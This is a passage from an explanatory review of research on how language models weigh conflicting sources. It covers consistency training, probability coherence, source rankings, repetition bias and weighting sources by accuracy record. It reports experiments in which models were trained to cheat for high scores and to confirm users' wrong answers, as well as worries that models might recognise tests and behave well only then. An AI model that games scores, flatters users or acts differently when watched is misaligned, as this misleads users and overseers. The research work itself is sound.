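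When the seeds came from a trusted source, accuracy rose by 3 to 26% across CREAK and two datasets that tested whether the model could use new facts. These gains show that a model can learn consequences that the method has written out. They are weaker evidence that the model will later work out the consequences of a new fact without this help.

### Training against irrelevant cues

Some rules require answers to stay the same. For example, the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, the largest whole number that divides both, is 7. A model asked for it should still answer 7 if the user adds, "I think it's 14."

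In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues had a model answer a question without the cue, then fine-tuned it to make the same answer more likely when the cue was present. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained the model's internal activity instead. They recorded the numbers inside the model as it read the prompt without the cue, held these fixed, and trained the model to produce numbers closer to them when the cue was present. Both groups reported improvements. The second group reported less *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and better resistance to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

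Both methods train the model to repeat its own answer to the plain question, right or wrong, which limits how far accuracy can rise. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time without a cue and 60% of the time after a misleading one. Perfect consistency would raise the 60% to 80%, but if helpful suggestions from users had raised accuracy to 90%, it would also lower that to 80%.

The training also assumes that the cue is irrelevant. A user's opinion can be evidence, and if users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, a suggestion should add 1.39 to that answer's log-odds. A model that always gives the same answer with and without the suggestion assigns the user a source weight of zero. That is reasonable for arithmetic the model can do, but less reasonable when the user is describing their own symptoms.

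In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained one of four faults into each of several models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, then applied both methods. Each figure in the table is the change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

| Fault | Training on internal activity | Training on answers |
|---|---|---|
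| Cheating to get a high score | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading word in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Confirming users' wrong answers | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Cheating and broadly harmful behaviour fell in at least 95% of runs. In the restaurant review tests, the word "ambiance" no longer predicted a good rating, although it had during the original training. Neither method had a clear effect on how much the models relied on the word.

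Models also complied more with harmful requests after various kinds of consistency training, although the training did not target this behaviour. On a compliance test scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning might have had the same effect, but a gain on one cue doesn't guarantee better behaviour elsewhere.

### Training for coherent probabilities

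If a forecaster expects her estimate of the chance of rain to be 80% on average tomorrow, it should be 80% today. In probability theory, a sequence whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested models for this property by having them answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Each answer stayed in the text but added no evidence, so the average probabilities should not have changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, they changed over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

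Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the model's real belief and train it to give them from the start. For an earlier and a later answer in the sequence, the loss is

−Σ p_later(a) × ln p_earlier(a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. Suppose the later probabilities of two answers are 60% and 40%, but the earlier ones are 80% and 20%. The loss is 0.78. It falls to its minimum, 0.67, when the earlier probabilities are also 60% and 40%. Training treats the later probabilities as fixed, so the earlier ones have to move.

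They also tried the simpler method of putting a few *seed answers* in the prompt. They got these by asking the plain question several times in separate conversations. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

The training used only commonsense questions, but drift also decreased on science and general knowledge questions, and in a second model, OLMo 3 7B. The table shows results for Llama with five seed answers. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

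| | Commonsense | Science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, direct question | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy, seed answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
| Accuracy, seed answers and training | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Calibration error, direct question | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| Calibration error, seed answers | 0.197 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Calibration error, seed answers and training | 0.067 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

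Accuracy held steady, and calibration was better than with direct questions on all three sets. On general knowledge, however, using seed answers worked better without the training. With one seed answer instead of five, the trained model's calibration error on science questions was 0.194, worse than with direct questions. The main accuracy results for the trained model all use seed answers, although the training was partly meant to make them unnecessary.

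The gain carried over to new subjects, but the consistency was always between repeated answers to the same question. A model that gives the same wrong option a probability of 100% every time has no drift. A model with no drift can also give inconsistent answers to different questions.

A Dutch book, the guaranteed loss described earlier, can measure that kind of conflict. If a model gives both "rain" and "no rain" a probability of 0.6, a trader can sell it tickets on both outcomes for 1.20 euros in total, pay out 1 euro on the winning ticket, and keep 0.20 euros whether or not it rains. If both probabilities were 0.4, the trader would buy the tickets instead.

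Dragonevskiy trained models to reduce this profit. He limits the trader to one ticket in total, so in this example it sells half a ticket of each kind and makes 0.10 euros. In general, the profit is

|p(rain) + p(no rain) − 1| / 2

The trader can also profit if the model gives one statement different probabilities in different formats. If the probability is 0.8 for a yes-or-no question in Russian and 0.5 for a true-or-false question in English, the trader buys at the lower price, sells at the higher one, and makes 0.15.

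In his first experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on factual questions and added the trader's profit to the ordinary loss. The profit from statements and their negations fell almost to zero, but in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on questions about chains of comparisons fell to chance. Some of the failed training gave every statement a probability of 0.5, and some gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but not with the facts. The ordinary loss did not prevent this, probably because it did not directly score all the statements the trader bet on.

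He therefore added a third term, so that training minimised

ordinary loss + 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²

where p is the model's probability for a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The third term applies only to statements whose truth is known. The table shows averages over ten runs, with a comparison group that received only ordinary fine-tuning.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | All three terms |
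|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from ordering statements | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, which had made the model more accurate but less coherent. Coherence also improved on ordering, a relation that the trader had never bet on. For example, if one mountain is higher than a second, and the second is higher than a third, the first must be higher than the third. In the first experiment, coherence on statements joined by "and" did not clearly improve on the original model. The training also worked with a new way of wording negations, which Dragonevskiy tested on another model, Phi-3.5. In that test, the trader's profit was 0.005, compared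 with 0.126 after ordinary fine-tuning.

A further test separated the effects of the terms. Without the trader, the term for truth cut the profit from negations from 0.282 to 0.118. Only the trader's bets reduced the profit across formats.

The method was less reliable on a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs ended with about 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with different settings avoided this, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved. Before any training, the same model had seemed almost perfectly coherent on most measures, partly because it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. Such probabilities can be coherent but wrong. For example, if a model gives "rain" 100% and "no rain" 0% on a dry day, no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. The paper is a single-author preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

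Dragonevskiy's trader bets on pairs of statements, so it misses conflicts that involve three or more. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of a home win, a draw and an away win, and 0.6 to each of them not happening. Each statement's probability and its negation's add up to 1, as they should. But the probabilities of the three results add up to 1.2, so a trader who bets on all three can profit by selling the model a bet on each result that pays a third of a euro if that result happens. The trader receives 0.40 euros, pays out 0.33, and keeps about 0.07.

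Andrews proposes a penalty that covers every such combination:

penalty = the highest profit a trader can guarantee from any set of bets with a total stake of 1

A program finds the bets that give the trader the best worst-case outcome. A *representation theorem* by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that the penalty is zero exactly when a single set of probabilities over all the possible outcomes could have produced the model's figures. If the penalty is zero, no other test of the same figures can find a broken probability rule. Earlier methods for training models to give coherent probabilities relied on correct examples or checked only selected rules.

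The full check can become slow because each unrelated yes-or-no event doubles the number of possible outcomes, so twenty such events have more than a million. Limiting the bets to small groups of statements, as Dragonevskiy does, keeps the calculation manageable but can miss conflicts.

Andrews also applies the idea to choices. Suppose apples cost 2 euros and pears 1 euro, and a model with 10 euros buys four apples and two pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys two apples and four pears. Each time it spends 10 euros, although the other basket would cost only 8. The first purchase therefore implies that it prefers the basket with more apples, and the second implies the opposite. The conflict disappears if both budgets are cut by 20%, so the penalty is 0.2. Another theorem covers beliefs and choices together, and a penalty based on it could target the mismatch that Pal and colleagues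 found between models' probabilities and their bets. Andrews has not trained a model with these penalties, so their effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Whether consistency training entrenches errors

Consistent answers can still be false, and training for consistency may strengthen the model's existing errors. If the model in the whale example had answered yes to "fish" 80% of the time and yes to "mammals" 30% of the time, the consistency term would mainly have lowered the probability of the true answer.

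Africa and Mani's results on sycophancy show that this can happen in practice. They first trained models on conversations in which users proposed a greatest common divisor and were always right, so the models learned to confirm the proposals. The models then often confirmed wrong proposals too, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Training against cues made this more common because it taught the models to repeat their answers to the plain prompts, which often had the same fault. Irpan and colleagues got better results, possibly because they started with ordinary models whose answers to plain prompts were mostly not sycophantic.

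The researchers also tested five methods in which a model generates its own training answers and selects or revises them. In one, the model wrote three answers and kept the one it gave the highest average probability, which raised the rate of sycophancy by 4.2 points on average. In another, it wrote a draft and then improved it, which raised the rate by 7.8 points on average. Training on a single unselected answer lowered the rate by 0.7 points. Across all the methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs.

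Selecting answers by score should make a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of three answers will then be sycophantic if any of the three is, so the share rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But when Africa and Mani checked, they found little relation between scores and faults in most cases, so this effect explains only part of what they observed.

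They suggest that the stability of a fault also matters. The sycophantic answers followed a nearly fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the cheating took many forms. The training answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for cheating as for sycophancy. A method that rewards consistency would then preserve the sycophancy and weaken the cheating. But this may not hold for larger models. In exploratory tests at 70 billion parameters, with one run per setting, consistency training made cheating more common.

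The faults were artificial, and the risk depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in the versions that had. This result is more worrying for developers who apply consistency training early than for those who apply it to a finished chatbot.

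Pres and colleagues mention this finding in one sentence without answering it directly, but some of their replies to other objections are relevant. They recommend combining consistency training with an ordinary objective, or limiting how far it can move the model from its earlier behaviour. Africa and Mani tested fine-tuning on targets from the models themselves, so their results do not show how well adding an ordinary objective would work. Dragonevskiy's experiments suggest that this combination can work if the known facts cover enough of the related statements. It would help less if the ordinary objective rewarded the same error. As Pres and colleagues note, training on people's preferences can itself make models sycophantic.

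Another objection is that someone still has to decide which answers should agree. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers conflict is often easier than writing a correct answer. That is true of the whale questions, but deciding when a user's opinion should count as evidence is harder. Pres and colleagues also accept that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it ought to adapt, and they do not propose making models perfectly consistent.

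Africa and Mani's last concern is that a model trained to behave consistently everywhere might form a picture of itself, learn to recognise tests, and behave well only during them. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to check, and that deception would be harder to maintain across many related questions. This depends on testing the descriptions against what the model does, because people can find a false explanation convincing. They recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards.

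## Which kinds of source models prefer, and how repetition changes the preference

Even a model that gives consistent answers has to favor one document over another when two of them conflict. In the ferry example, a model might favor the island's newspaper because it is a newspaper, or the two travel sites because their claim appears twice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested both influences in *Whose Facts Win?*, using invented facts and sources so that the models could not use what they had learned in training.

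### Invented facts from invented sources

The researchers took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and wrote copies that differed in one detail. For example, two otherwise identical tables give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. A model read both tables in a pair and answered a question about the disputed detail with A or B.

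Each table could carry the name of a source, which was a government agency (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a newspaper named after a fictional town, a person with a common American name, or a social media user (such as @GrantedMortal7505). The 13 models, all publicly downloadable, came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. They correctly identified a source's type at least 98% of the time. With no sources named, they chose the altered detail in 49 to 54% of cases, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

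Schuster and colleagues measured how far the names moved a model's answer:

source preference = P(answer, sources named) − P(same answer, no sources named)

The probabilities are those the model gives to A and B as its next word, rescaled to add up to 1. A positive result means the names moved the model towards the first source's answer. The subtraction removes any preference the model has for the answer itself. Many models also strongly favoured either the first or the second table, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

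Suppose a model favours whichever table comes second, giving the first table's answer a probability of 30% and the second's 70% when no sources are named. Naming a registry as the source of one table raises the probability of that table's answer from 30% to 50% when the table comes first, and from 70% to 85% when it comes second. The preference for the registry is 20 points in the first case and 15 in the second, or 17.5 on average.

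Percentage points can understate the influence of sources in a model that leans heavily towards one position. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger lean tended to have weaker source preferences (rank correlation of −0.4), so they regard their estimates as conservative.

### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, each model's choices formed a consistent order. A model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to people, for instance, also preferred government to people. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (people and social media users). The combined ranking, calculated with a method used to count votes in elections, put government first, newspapers second, and people and social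 media users last.

The researchers measured agreement between the models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W is based on the total of the ranks that the 13 models gave each of the four types of source. With perfect agreement the totals would be 13, 26, 39 and 52, and with no agreement they would all be 32.5. W is the sum of the squared distances from 32.5, divided by 845, the value of that sum under perfect agreement. W was 0.74, and it stayed between 0.71 and 0.83 when they changed the answer labels, reworded the instruction or drew less attention to the sources. The combined ranking did not change.

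All the models also tended to side with popular sources, both newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, so the models were not just choosing the bigger number. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, although the paper cites studies in which people found men more credible.

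When neither table names a source, nothing in the input shows which date is right, so the best response is to give no answer. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them. The preferences persisted among the remaining answers, and 11 models produced the same ranking as before.

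### Stated preferences that oppose behaviour

Asking a model which source it finds more credible would be much quicker than inferring its preference from its choices between tables. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods on 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or older against younger people, for a total of 195 comparisons across models. In 139, the stated preference pointed in the same direction as the behaviour and was stronger. In 38, or about 19%, the model clearly favoured one kind of source when asked and the other when it answered factual questions.

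These reversals tended to come from models that had behaved differently from the rest. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when they chose between tables, but both rated older people as more credible when asked. Across all the contrasts, agreement between the models was 0.59 for behaviour and 0.77 for stated preferences. Asking models directly therefore makes them seem more alike than they are, so their behaviour needs to be tested separately, as it did when their bets did not match their stated probabilities.

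### What repetition does

The researchers next set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. They measured how far each version moved the average preference from its value with one table on each side.

| Support for the social media claim | Change in preference (points) | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
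| One table that names both users | 6.17 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |

The number of copies of the text mattered far more than the number of people making the claim. The effect was about 34 points when two users each posted a table, but only about 6 points when two users were named above one table, although both cases provide the same evidence. When one user's table appeared twice, the effect was still 30 points, even though this provides less evidence than either of the other cases.

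This *repetition bias* also reversed the usual preference for named sources in most models, which chose an unattributed claim that appeared twice over an attributed claim that appeared once. The bias was strongest when neither side had a source, so named sources still had some influence. Schuster and colleagues compare it to the *illusory truth effect*, in which people judge a statement more accurate if they have seen it before. They warn that it could help propagandists, who can easily publish the same claim on many pages.

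To counter the effect of repetition, the researchers instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources on each side and to ignore simple repetition. The instruction strengthened the original preferences, but it restored the original order only in the largest Llama model.

### Training a model to ignore the second copy

The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, with a method similar to the consistency training against irrelevant cues. They kept the original model fixed and trained a copy of it. When the copy saw a repeated table, its answers had to match those the original gave without the repetition. The loss was

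loss = λ × D(p, q) + (1 − λ) × D(p, r)

Here p stands for the original model's probabilities for A and B on an input without repetition, q for the copy's probabilities on that same input, and r for the copy's probabilities when one table appears twice. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p, q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a))

The sum runs over the two answers, and D is 0 when the two sets are equal. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so matching the original on repeated inputs counted for 80% of the loss.

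Suppose the original gives the government's answer 70% and the user's answer 30%, but these figures swap when the user's table appears twice. The copy starts out identical to the original, so the first part of the loss is 0. The second divergence is 0.34, which makes the loss 0.27. If training moves the copy to 60% and 40% on both inputs, the loss falls to 0.02. The copy now ignores the repetition, but its preference for the government's answer is slightly weaker than the original's. A final 200 training steps used only the first part of the loss, to recover more of the original preference.

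The training used 1,500 examples based on 12 of the fictional entities, with newspapers and people as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, so neither the facts nor these types of source had appeared in the copy's training examples. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points. The third and sixth rows show the preference minus the effect of repetition, so a negative figure means that repetition outweighs the preference.

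| Conflict | Original model | Trained copy with credibility prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repeating the claim with no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference that remains | −16.3 | 12.0 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repeating the social media claim | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference that remains | −29.8 | 1.9 |

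The effect of repetition fell by 79% in the first conflict and 78% in the second, and government now kept its lead in both, although barely in the second. The original preference also shrank by more than a quarter in the first conflict and almost tripled in the second. Only the trained copy was instructed to assess the sources' credibility, so these figures do not isolate the effect of training.

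The method could also teach a model to ignore real corroboration. Suppose a government agency is right 90% of the time and two independent users are each right 80% of the time. The agency's report adds 2.20 to the log-odds and the two users' reports together add 2.77, so a model should believe the users if they disagree with the agency. After training, the models' preferences differed less between cases where two users had one table and cases where they had two. This is more consistent, since the evidence is the same, but the models might now give the second user too little weight in both cases.

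A simple program could have deleted the duplicate tables in this experiment. Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to remove from real documents, where the same claim appears in different words, and that removing them without regard to their sources could be a mistake. They do not know whether their training would work in such cases. All their tests used tables with equally plausible claims and asked for single-letter answers without reasoning.

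### Real publishers, journals and shops

A real newspaper's name conveys its reputation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on well-known news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. They wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed each story to a different outlet, and asked the models which had higher journalistic standards. They used similar tests for research papers and products.

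Larger models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Phi-4, had clear preferences that were similar across models. Small models had weaker preferences. Preferences varied more between news outlets than between journals or shops.

These results don't by themselves show a fault, because when two stories have the same content, only the outlet's name could indicate which has the higher standards. A model that uses the name is arguably doing what the question asks. The preferences also changed sensibly with the subject. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of electronics comparisons and 51% of grocery comparisons.

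Other changes are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given its handle on the social network X. Giving an outlet's age instead of its founding year also affected some models' choices, although the two contain the same information. An imitation of a trusted name may easily mislead a model that relies on the form of a name.

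In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used stories about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. Each model chose one of three articles about an event. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. With the names hidden, most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than the others, and showing the names increased the gap. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, models chose it more often. Part of the apparent political preference for certain content is therefore a preference for certain publishers.

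Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Telling them what to look for worked better. When GPT-4.1 nano chose between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. A model can read prices from the page, but to follow an instruction not to be biased, it has to detect its own preference and work out how far to correct for it, which is probably much harder.

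Khan and colleagues did not identify where the preferences come from. They counted how often outlets' names appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News appeared near the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often and ranked high.

### Documents against users

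*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families weigh documents, users and their own training. The models answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, the prompt could include a right or wrong claim from a user, from a document, or from both in either order. The wording was the same for both sources except for the attribution.

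They first asked each question without any claims to find out what the model would answer on its own. Then they fitted a formula to its answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + own knowledge + user's claim + document's claim

The own-knowledge term applies if the model answered correctly without help. The other two terms depend on whether each source is present and whether it is right. For GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, a correct claim from a user multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 12.1, and one from a document multiplied them by 18.4. In log-odds, these source weights are 2.5 and 2.9. The user multiplier divided by the document multiplier is 0.66, and any ratio below 1 means the document has more influence.

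The ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.90 and a range of 0.43 to 1.55. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to strengthen the preference for documents. The average ratio fell from 1.19 in the raw Llama models to 0.85 in the finished ones, and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3. However, the preference almost disappeared, with average ratios close to 1, when the claims included some context from the question instead of just stating an answer. This suggests that how a claim is written can matter more than who makes it.

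Most of the models accepted claims from both sources far too readily. Models that had answered correctly on their own kept their answer, on average, only 31 to 41% of the time after reading a wrong claim, depending on the source and the question set. When they had answered wrongly, they adopted a correct claim 78 to 90% of the time. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the useful corrections but keeps fewer than half of its right answers after reading a wrong claim. Between 67 and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the test.

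To reduce this, the researchers fine-tuned two models on questions paired with right, wrong and conflicting claims. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the questions alone. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy, averaged over both question sets.

| Training | No claims | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 96.7% | 10.7% |
| Questions alone | 76.1% | 96.7% | 21.4% |
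| Questions with claims | 74.6% | 89.6% | 51.7% |

Compared with training on the questions alone, training with claims more than doubled accuracy when the claims were wrong, but lowered it by 7 points when they were correct. From these figures, the model trained with claims does better overall only if fewer than about 81% of the claims are correct. The training taught the model to trust its own knowledge more. It could not teach the model to recognise reliable sources, because the claims gave no sign of which sources deserved trust.

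### Whether any ranking is right

Schuster and colleagues describe the models' ranking without endorsing it, because there is "no perfect, context-free source hierarchy". They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that companies can capture regulators and that official accounts can drown out marginalised people who know more about their own situation. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans had good reason to find an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than a newspaper, the Soviet *Pravda*. Khan and colleagues likewise decline to say which preferences are desirable.

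The invented facts may also have favoured government sources. The researchers chose agencies to suit each kind of entity, so a civil registry reported on a person's details. A registry is a good source for a date of birth, but a less obvious one for hair colour, which the tables also included. A passenger's post may be a better source than the transport ministry or the newspaper on whether a particular ferry sailed last Sunday.

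It is therefore best to treat the type of source as a starting point and replace it with better information, such as the source's record of accuracy, when that is available. However source types are ranked, a model is wrong to give one user's table more weight because it appears twice, since the second copy adds no evidence. It is also wrong to trust an organisation less because a page gives its handle instead of its name, since this doesn't change how reliable the organisation is.

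Developers' published rules give only partial guidance. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks for good judgment instead of a ranking of sources. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. These examples do not settle which source Claude should trust when a registry and a newspaper conflict. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. None of the three studies tested a Claude model, so their results do not show how well it follows this advice.

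OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for OpenAI's models, and the company likewise acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the spec's central "chain of command" as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The first version of the spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and any instructions inside them as information. Anthropic's document has the same rule for instructions in emails, search results and other material that Claude reads.

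These rules about instructions protect a model against a web page that tells it to delete a user's files, but they do not determine how much to believe the page's factual claims. For example, a ferry company's page is probably a better source than the user on when the ferry leaves, even though the user has more authority to tell the model what to do. The preference for documents that Li and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a chain of command that puts users first.

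## Whether models weight sources by their record of accuracy

Suppose the newspaper in the ferry example was right about timetables in seven of its last eight reports, and one of the travel sites was right in only four of its last eight. A model should favour the newspaper when the two disagree, and the travel site if their records were swapped. Zhang and colleagues found that several models could identify the better record almost perfectly, but this hardly ever changed their answers.

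### Exchanging two sources' records

The researchers gave 13 models 500 fictional scenarios. In one, a trusted record gives the location of a binder at 10:00. Later, one source reports that the binder is in the upper cabinet, and another reports that it is in the lower one. The model has to choose the location with better support for 14:00. The prompt also describes eight earlier cases for each source in which a trusted check showed whether the source was right. One source was right in seven cases and the other in four. The researchers then swapped the two sources' accuracy records and left everything else unchanged.

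Suppose the source with the better record reports the upper cabinet. If the binder is there, the better source is right and the other is wrong, which has a probability of 7/8 × 4/8. If the binder is in the lower cabinet, the better source is wrong and the other is right, which has a probability of 1/8 × 4/8. If both locations were equally likely beforehand, the odds for the upper cabinet are

(7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8) = 7

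or 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%. The weaker source doesn't affect the result, because it is right only half the time. Eight cases are a small sample, so a cautious observer might estimate the better source's accuracy as 8/10, using the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2). The odds would still be 4 to 1. Exchanging the records reverses the odds, so the model should switch its answer.

For two possible answers, A and B, the researchers calculated

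swap effect = P(B, when B's source has the better record) − P(B, when A's source has it)

The effect is 0 points if the model never changes its choice and 100 if it always follows the better record. The model was also asked, in separate requests, which source had the better record, and it did not see its answer when it made its choice.

The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and the nine models that identified the better record in at least 85% of cases. The last three columns give each effect in percentage points.

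| Model | Identified better record | Swapping records | Independent evidence | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
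| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 13.7 | 20.8 |

The first eight models were almost equally good at identifying the better record, but GPT-6 Sol followed it every time and Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice. Claude Opus 4.7 was in between, with a swap effect that ranged from 21 points for questions about versions to 52 for questions about locations.

Qwen3.8-27B might have had only a rough estimate of the records, since it gave both counts correctly in only 36% of cases. But adding the exact counts to the prompt left its swap effect at zero. The same addition raised the effect to about 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23 in Qwen3.6-27B.

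A small swap effect can be reasonable. The 7 to 1 odds cover only the two sources' records, and the prompt also gives the binder's location at 10:00. If a model's probability that the binder stayed there is more than seven times its probability that the binder moved, its choice should stay the same after the swap. The reports in this test also identified the binder incompletely, which is another reason to give them less weight. The swap may also have changed a model's probability, for example from 60% to 90%, without changing its choice. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues did not mark either choice as correct.

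The Qwen models answered without reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' settings. This difference may explain part of the gap between GPT-6 Sol and the Qwen models, but it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.4 did so much worse than GPT-6 Sol.

Models may also give different weights to two sources with the same record if the sources explain their success differently. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an informant attributed a good forecasting record either to a measuring post or to a spirit. Every model relied less on the informant's later claims about nature when the informant credited a spirit, although the forecasts were identical. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, crediting a spirit reduced reliance more than appealing to intuition did, while for Claude Haiku and Qwen the two reduced it about equally. It may be reasonable to trust the informant with the measuring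 post more, because others can check that method, which gives some reason to expect the record to continue.

### Independent evidence, event times and text order

Zhang and colleagues also tested cases in which two reports supported the same answer. The reports either came from two separate observations or both passed on the same observation. If each source is right seven times out of eight, two separate observations add 3.89 to the log-odds of that answer, while a shared observation adds 1.95. If each source is right half the time, the reports should add nothing in either case.

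GPT-5.4 chose the reported answer 70 percentage points more often when the observations were separate, and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 55 points more often. But GPT-5.4's effect was still above 60 points when both sources had been right in only four of eight cases. Claude's effect was larger for these sources than for sources with good records, possibly because it often accepted a single observation from a good source, which left less room for an increase. Both models seem to have counted independent sources without properly considering how accurate those sources had been.

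GPT-6 Sol's effect of 0.7 points may not mean that it failed to notice independence. The model chose the reported answer 94 points more often when both sources had good records than when both had poor ones. It apparently accepted the answer after one good observation but not after two poor ones. In a different set of cases, replacing a shared observation with a separate one changed its choices by 42 points.

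The *repetition bias* that Schuster and colleagues found was less consistent across these models. Repetition moved Claude's choices by 17 points, GPT-5.4's by 3, and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 in the opposite direction.

Moving the reports within the text changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points, although their order should not matter because the researchers kept the stated times the same. Exchanging the sources' records of accuracy changed its choices by less than 1 point. The time of the reported event should matter, because a report about 08:00 is out of date if a trusted record describes 10:00, while a report about noon is not. This difference in time changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 points and Claude's by 25.

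When the prompt included a trusted record of the state at 14:00, all nine models in the table answered correctly in at least 96% of cases. They could therefore understand the scenarios, but they differed widely when they had to weigh conflicting evidence.

### Adding a rule for weighing evidence

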